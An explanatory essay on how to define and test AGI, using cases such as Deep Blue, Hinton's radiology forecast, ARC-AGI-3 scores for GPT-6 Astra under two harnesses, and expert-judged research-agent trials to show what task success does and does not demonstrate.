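There is a 40 per cent chance that a single AI system will pass the following trial by the end of 2035. The system must learn 20 office jobs from the materials that employers give new staff, then do each job for three months. In at least 18 of the jobs, it must complete 95 per cent of its assignments to the standard of the median worker with two years' experience, at no more than that worker's wage. It may use the same software, records and internet access as the worker, but gets no extra human help. Three employers in each field will judge the work without knowing who or what produced it.

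The 40 per cent is only an illustration. Each part of the forecast excludes something that the original sentence left open, and a different choice could move the date:

| Part | Choice in this forecast | A different choice |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities | Learning and doing 20 office jobs | Including nursing and plumbing would require robots and probably mean a later date |
| Human comparison | The median worker with two years' experience | Requiring the system to beat the best worker in each field would mean a later date |
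| Reliability | 95 per cent of assignments | METR's usual 50 per cent would be much easier to reach |
| Cost | No more than the worker's wage | The Forecasting Research Institute's limit of five times the cost of labour might allow an earlier date |
| Permitted tools | Whatever the worker has | A human supervisor who corrected mistakes would let a weaker system pass |
| Judge | Three employers in each field | Automatic marking would be cheaper but would favour jobs with clear right answers |

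The forecaster still has to say how the organisers will choose the 20 jobs. Otherwise, a company could pick the ones its system does best. She also needs to set a minimum number of assignments for each job, so that a system is unlikely to reach the 95 per cent standard by luck. Suppose a system's true success rate is 90 per cent. If each job has only 20 assignments, the system needs 19 successes to reach the standard, and it has about a 39 per cent chance of doing so in any one job. With 200 assignments, its chance of reaching the standard falls to about 1 per cent.

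The forecast also needs a rule for what happens if nobody pays for the trial. If a missing trial counts as a failure, the 40 per cent has to account for the chance that nobody organises one, so the forecast is no longer only about what AI can do. Treating the forecast as void instead would avoid this problem, but there may then be nothing to check in 2035.

A forecaster who finds a 20-job definition too narrow can publish several forecasts, such as one for office work, one for learning a manual trade and one for the share of office work that AI actually does. An employer, a trade school and a finance ministry can then each plan around the forecast that concerns them.

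## Does success on tasks show the ability that was named?

If a system passed the 20-job trial in 2035, the forecaster would know that her prediction had come true, but she could still be wrong about what the result meant. How much a success shows depends on how else the system could have achieved it. A system that had learned all 20 jobs from staff training materials would probably cope with a twenty-first, but one whose developers had obtained those materials early and used them to prepare it might not.

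People have drawn conclusions about wider ability from a chess match, software that reads X-rays, unfamiliar computer games and AI agents' attempts at research.

### Deep Blue and the moving boundary

Many researchers once expected that a machine able to win at chess would be able to do many other things. In 1958, Newell, Simon and Cliff Shaw suggested that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that programs able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence.

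In May 1997, Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½ to 2½ in a six-game match. The match measured only skill at chess. Deep Blue examined roughly 200 million positions a second on chips that IBM had designed for the game, and it couldn't have played draughts without new programming. According to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, people had treated chess as a stand-in for thinking, but chess suddenly mattered less after the match.

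One reading, which the article attributes to Hofstadter, is that whenever machines acquire an ability that once seemed uniquely human, people downgrade it to a mechanical skill so that humans stay special. On this reading, people would not have downgraded chess if Kasparov had won.

The other reading is that people corrected a bad measure. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence, shows how this could be reasonable. Let *A* be the hypothesis that a machine has wide ability, and *W* the event that it wins at chess:

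P(*A* | *W*) = P(*A*) P(*W* | *A*) ÷ [P(*A*) P(*W* | *A*) + P(not *A*) P(*W* | not *A*)]

Suppose someone in 1990 gave a new chess machine a 10 per cent chance of having wide ability, and thought it would win 90 per cent of the time if it did and 1 per cent of the time if it didn't. A win would raise their estimate to about 91 per cent. But if they learned that a fast enough search wins 90 per cent of the time without wide ability, a win would leave their estimate at 10 per cent, so they would be right to stop counting chess wins as evidence of wide ability.

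In February 1996, after Deep Blue won its first game against Kasparov, Hofstadter told The New York Times that he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't. That realisation was his reason for giving up a prediction he had published 17 years earlier.

We can therefore tell the two readings apart by asking whether the person who drops a test can point to a way of passing it without the named ability. By this standard, the neglect of the Turing test looks more like moved goalposts. Scientific American notes that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 decisively passed a Turing test in 2025 and barely made the news. In that experiment, by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges talked to a person and a machine for five minutes each. They took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time when its prompt told it to play a particular character, and 36 per cent when it didn't. A sceptic can fairly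 say that five minutes of small talk is an easy test and that the result depended heavily on the prompt. But unlike Deep Blue, GPT-4.5 could also do many other things.

How a system learned also affects what a win shows. AlphaZero and Deep Blue both played chess better than any person, but only AlphaZero's results were some evidence that the system could learn another board game, because it had used a single learning procedure to master chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi.

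### The forecast about radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, told a Toronto conference in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, then allowed that it might take ten, which would be 2026.

He didn't say what it would do better at. The evidence at the time came from networks that sorted images, and a collection of labelled scans can be a poor test even of image reading. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from several American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai in New York, 34 per cent of the X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 per cent of those from the National Institutes of Health. The network could tell almost perfectly which of these two sources an X-ray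 came from, partly from details such as the metal markers that technicians place on the patient.

On the combined images, a program given only the hospital each X-ray came from would have ranked a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it about 86 per cent of the time. It would not have needed any ability to recognise disease. In three of five comparisons, the network did significantly worse on X-rays from a hospital it hadn't trained on.

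Later systems did better in real clinics. In the MASAI trial in Sweden, which involved about 106,000 women, software rated each mammogram's risk so that radiologists could read most of them once instead of twice. Radiologists using the software found 29 per cent more cancers with 44 per cent fewer readings. The trial tested the software on women who came for screening, most of them healthy, so it is much stronger evidence than a score on labelled images. The trial supports a claim about reading mammograms with radiologists involved.

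Meanwhile, hospitals kept hiring radiologists. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic had more than 400, 55 per cent more than in 2016, even though it used AI extensively. Deena Mousa reported in Works in Progress in September 2025 that American training programmes had offered a record 1,208 radiology positions that year, 4 per cent more than the year before. In a 2024 survey of European Society of Radiology members, 48 per cent of respondents used AI, up from 20 per cent in 2018.

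Part of the explanation is that radiologists do more than read images. A study in Vancouver found that they spent about 36 per cent of their time on interpretation. The rest included supervising scans, talking to other doctors and teaching. If software cut the reading time by 44 per cent, as in Sweden, it would save

0.36 × 0.44 ≈ 0.16

or 16 per cent of the total. A 19 per cent rise in the amount of work would then be enough to keep the same number of radiologists busy. The two figures come from different kinds of work, so this is only a rough illustration, but it shows how a large improvement on one task can have a small effect on a job.

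Employment figures can't show whether Hinton was right about image reading. If software read every scan perfectly but the law required a doctor's signature, hospitals would still employ radiologists. The figures do show that his advice was bad, since a student who began training in 2016 entered a profession short of staff. Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. If he had said "reading scans" in 2016, fewer people would have taken his forecast to be about the whole profession. These figures mostly describe software that handles one kind of image, so they are weak evidence of what a general model released in 2026 could do in a hospital.

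### ARC-AGI-3 and GPT-6 Astra

Chess and X-rays were familiar tasks that developers could prepare for. François Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency in learning, co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation to run tests that are harder to prepare for. *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) describes the foundation's latest benchmark, a set of abstract, turn-based games. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the benchmark has hundreds of handmade environments and thousands of levels, with no instructions, rules or stated goals. People can solve every environment, but any player has to try things, work out how the environment behaves, guess what counts as winning and then plan how to win.

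At its launch in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.50 per cent. On 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave it two scores, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent. The model was the same in both cases, but the harness was different. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward whatever notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next, in a form outsiders can't read, and condenses long histories so that the model can build on its earlier work. ARC Prize ran both at several levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works through a problem before it acts:

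| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Raising the reasoning effort from medium to maximum added 24 points with the Standard harness but almost nothing with the adapter. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter even when reasoning effort was set to "none". This suggests that Astra's main difficulty with the Standard harness was retaining what it had already worked out. More effort also cost less, because Astra finished the games in fewer moves.

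Whether 62.7 or 99.9 is the right score depends on what Astra is being compared with. A comparison with other models should use the Standard harness for all of them. Constantin points out that many reports, including one on her own site, compare Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the Standard harness. Astra's score on that harness was 62.7 per cent, which is still a huge improvement. The adapter is arguably fairer for comparing Astra with a person, because people remember their reasoning from one move to the next. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* makes this comparison, although it wrongly implies that the Standard harness leaves the model with no memory.

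Constantin goes too far in her headline by crediting the harness instead of the model. A harness can't solve a game by itself, and she doesn't say in her article how Sol would score with the adapter. That score would help show how much of the gain came from Astra.

The comparison with people also depends on the harness. ARC Prize reports that Astra took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. Research & Development World says this was a maximum-effort run with the adapter, in which Astra averaged 51.7 per cent fewer moves per level. ARC Prize also found that Astra recorded the rules of each game in its own compact notation. Gary Marcus welcomed this in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), because he had argued for almost a decade that AI needs explicit models of the world. He thought the main unknown was how robust the ability would be outside such games.

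### The claims that AGI had arrived

OpenAI's launch materials didn't formally claim that Astra was AGI, according to Business Standard, but the company's president, Greg Brockman, came close to saying so. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports him saying at the launch that people might look back and decide AGI was created at about this time, perhaps with this model. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he called AGI "this blurry thing" and said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise. He guessed that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI. The AGI Society attributes a firmer statement, "I do think we're there", to the same interview, but it isn't in the published transcript, so he may have said it elsewhere.

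Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was less cautious and declared that AGI had arrived. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, notes that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips, with 400,000 more to come. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reports that this was his second such declaration of 2026, and that he had based the earlier one on the popularity of AI agents. His commercial interest doesn't make him wrong, but his claim has no fixed meaning if it can rest on popularity one month and a new model another.

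Since neither man gave a definition or a test, the AGI Society compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed. It found no generally accepted test, and no direct results for Astra on some of the proposed ones. It also warned against counting the abilities of different systems together. OpenAI's proposed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations came from a more capable internal model, and Astra only helped to formalise and check it.

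ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. After Astra scored 99.9 per cent on ARC Prize's test, the organisation's president, Greg Kamradt, wrote that this was meaningful progress and that "we are not claiming that it is AGI." ARC Prize had said the same about a perfect score when it launched the test, so it did not change its standard in response to the result. The test uses bounded, deterministic games, in which the same move in the same position always has the same result, unlike work with customers or patients. A perfect score would show that a system learns such games efficiently, but not that it can acquire any skill a human can.

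OpenAI's charter judges whether a system is AGI by economically valuable work. Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, up from 65.7 per cent for Sol, and the average time per task fell from 75 minutes to 40. It scored 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can carry out business workflows with several steps. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) adds that OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of professional work. None of this rules out that Astra is AGI in the charter's sense, but the score that spread most widely came from a test that doesn't measure economically valuable work.

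### Whether language models were already general

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, the Google researcher who co-wrote the 2023 essay on AGI with Peter Norvig, thinks the AGI announcements came years late. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, he distinguishes how general a system is from how well it performs. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models were general, even though they could barely write a coherent paragraph.

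He argues that language models are trained on a single task, predicting the next word of a text. It is one task in the way that playing chess is, but doing it well requires grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world. He therefore suggests that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. People who lose language through brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess, but he says language and reasoning are not so cleanly separated in language models. Users can ask these models for an open-ended range of things.

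This is probably the clearest case of success on one task carrying over to many others, and it explains why a language model's score can mean more than Deep Blue's did. But a model that can be asked for anything may still answer badly, and his argument doesn't set a threshold for how good the answers must be. A forecaster who accepted his definition would have no arrival date for AGI left to predict, and would have to forecast levels of performance instead.

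Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to read the whole internet or use so much computing power on simple questions. He says it would be more compact than a person and learn better from less reading. ARC-AGI-3 tests only part of this. Astra needed fewer moves than most people to learn a new game, but the score doesn't account for what it had learned beforehand. Someone who cares only about what a trained system can do can ignore Bach's objection.

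Goertzel says he has used Astra and found that it works faster than he does but does nothing he couldn't do himself and lacks a creative spark. The lack of creativity counts against Astra under a definition that includes original work. But a system that did everything Goertzel can do, and did it faster, would meet most definitions of human-level AI. His experience also covers only the jobs he gave Astra.

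### Newer claims, in November 2026

The same dispute has since moved to newer systems and to the word "superintelligence". On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Two days later, Elon Musk wrote that undeniable superintelligence had arrived. According to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), he did not name the model or give specific evidence in his post. Two days is very little time for mathematicians to check such a proof, and even a correct one would be the joint work of a model and a professional mathematician.

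The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that AI cannot yet drive a car in all conditions, which most 17-year-olds learn to do in about 20 hours of practice. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes one user's answer that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. Another user said that driverless taxis already carry passengers. LeCun's example is a good reply to a claim that AI can now do everything people can, but it has little bearing on a claim about mathematics. Musk didn't say which he meant, so it is unclear whether LeCun refuted him.

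Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, shows how much a stated definition helps. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he defines AGI as an AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. He says this excludes physical work, dealing with people and most whole jobs. He then gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 varied assignments. With no public instructions to follow, it turned a small keyboard with light-up keys into a games console and wrote six games for it. Asked to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year for 20 minutes of his time a month, it screened 22 ideas, chose a newsletter about upcoming park and water projects, and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues.

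Mollick's verdict was "almost" AGI because the model still fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks. A reader can disagree with him about particular assignments and still know what he was claiming. The two assignments also differ in what success would show. Anyone can check at once whether the keyboard plays games, but even a well-researched business plan doesn't show that the business would make $20,000, which would take a year to find out.

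### Research agents and the authors' verdict

Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used expert judgement instead of the answer key that most tests rely on. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the answers couldn't have been in the model's training data. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome.

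An automatic test of the engineering alone might have recorded two successes. Anyone who then claimed that AI could do AI research would have mistaken part of a job for the whole, as listeners did with Hinton's forecast. Research also includes deciding which experiment would settle the question and whether the result means anything.

Two questions are a very small sample, though. If the agents' work had a chance *p* of being judged acceptable on each of two independent attempts, the chance of two rejections would be (1 − *p*)², which is 25 per cent when *p* is one half and doesn't fall below 5 per cent until *p* is above about 78 per cent. So the study can rule out little more than the possibility that the agents' research is nearly always acceptable.

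People's papers are often rejected too. NeurIPS turns down roughly three-quarters of the papers it receives, so two papers chosen at random would both fail more than half the time. Authors who have already answered a question in their own way may also judge other answers harshly. Still, the rejections and METR's low opinion of the evaluations that models designed are both consistent with agents that are good at engineering and weak at research judgement. They don't show how weak that judgement is or how long the weakness will last.

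### Where success carried over, and which tests narrow the gap

Success on a task carried over best when the new situation required what the system had actually learned. The software in the Swedish trial had learned to recognise signs of cancer, which look much the same in next year's patients. Next-word prediction carried over to translation and programming because text contains both. The pneumonia network's score carried over badly to new hospitals because the network had learned, in part, to identify where an X-ray came from.

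Astra's success at unfamiliar games came with better computer use, but not with better results on every test. Live Science reports that Astra matched Sol on the general index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis and ranked below Sol on the firm's version of GDPval. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* calls Sol fantastic at coding and work as an agent, but Sol scored 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Coding, office work and learning new games therefore seem to be partly separate abilities in current models, so a forecast about one of them needs a test of that ability.

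Some kinds of test leave fewer ways to succeed without the named ability. The simplest precaution is to use material from somewhere the developers have never seen, as Zech and colleagues did with a new hospital. Similarly, PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index so that AI companies can't train on most of it. Live Science had Astra behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the earlier index. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) gives scores of 57 for Astra and 49 for Fable 5.1 on the new one. The reversal shows that a ranking of "general intelligence" can depend on which questions the tester picks. It doesn't prove that anyone had trained on the old questions, since the firm may also have changed the mix of abilities tested.

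Testers can also change the conditions and see how the score changes. ARC Prize had to compare its two runs to find that memory between moves mattered more than effort. A harness can also make a model perform worse. Brockman says some of the written instructions OpenAI prepared to guide earlier models now lower Astra's performance. A test with only one harness may therefore overstate or understate what a model could do in an office that sets it up differently.

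Examining how a system reached its answer can reveal a shortcut that the score doesn't show. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 recordings of two earlier models' moves, along with their written reasoning. Both models had scored below half a per cent, so their scores gave almost no information about where they went wrong. This kind of analysis is slow, and a model's written reasoning may not fully reflect how it chose its moves.

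Sceptics can also read too much into those low scores. Anyone who concluded in March 2026 that AI models couldn't learn unfamiliar games was right about the models they had seen, but the conclusion was out of date by September. The radiology software of 2016 and the research agents of July 2026 may be equally poor guides to what later systems can do. A success or failure shows only what one system could or couldn't do under particular conditions.

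For open-ended work, the most informative test would be a larger version of the one by Kirgis and colleagues. Testers could give 20 unpublished questions to AI agents and to human researchers, with the same time and computing power, and ask several experts to judge the results without knowing who produced them. If the experts rejected all 20 of the agents' results, the testers could be fairly confident that the agents' true success rate was below about 14 per cent. They could also compare the agents' rate with the human rate, instead of with a standard that many researchers would also fail to meet.
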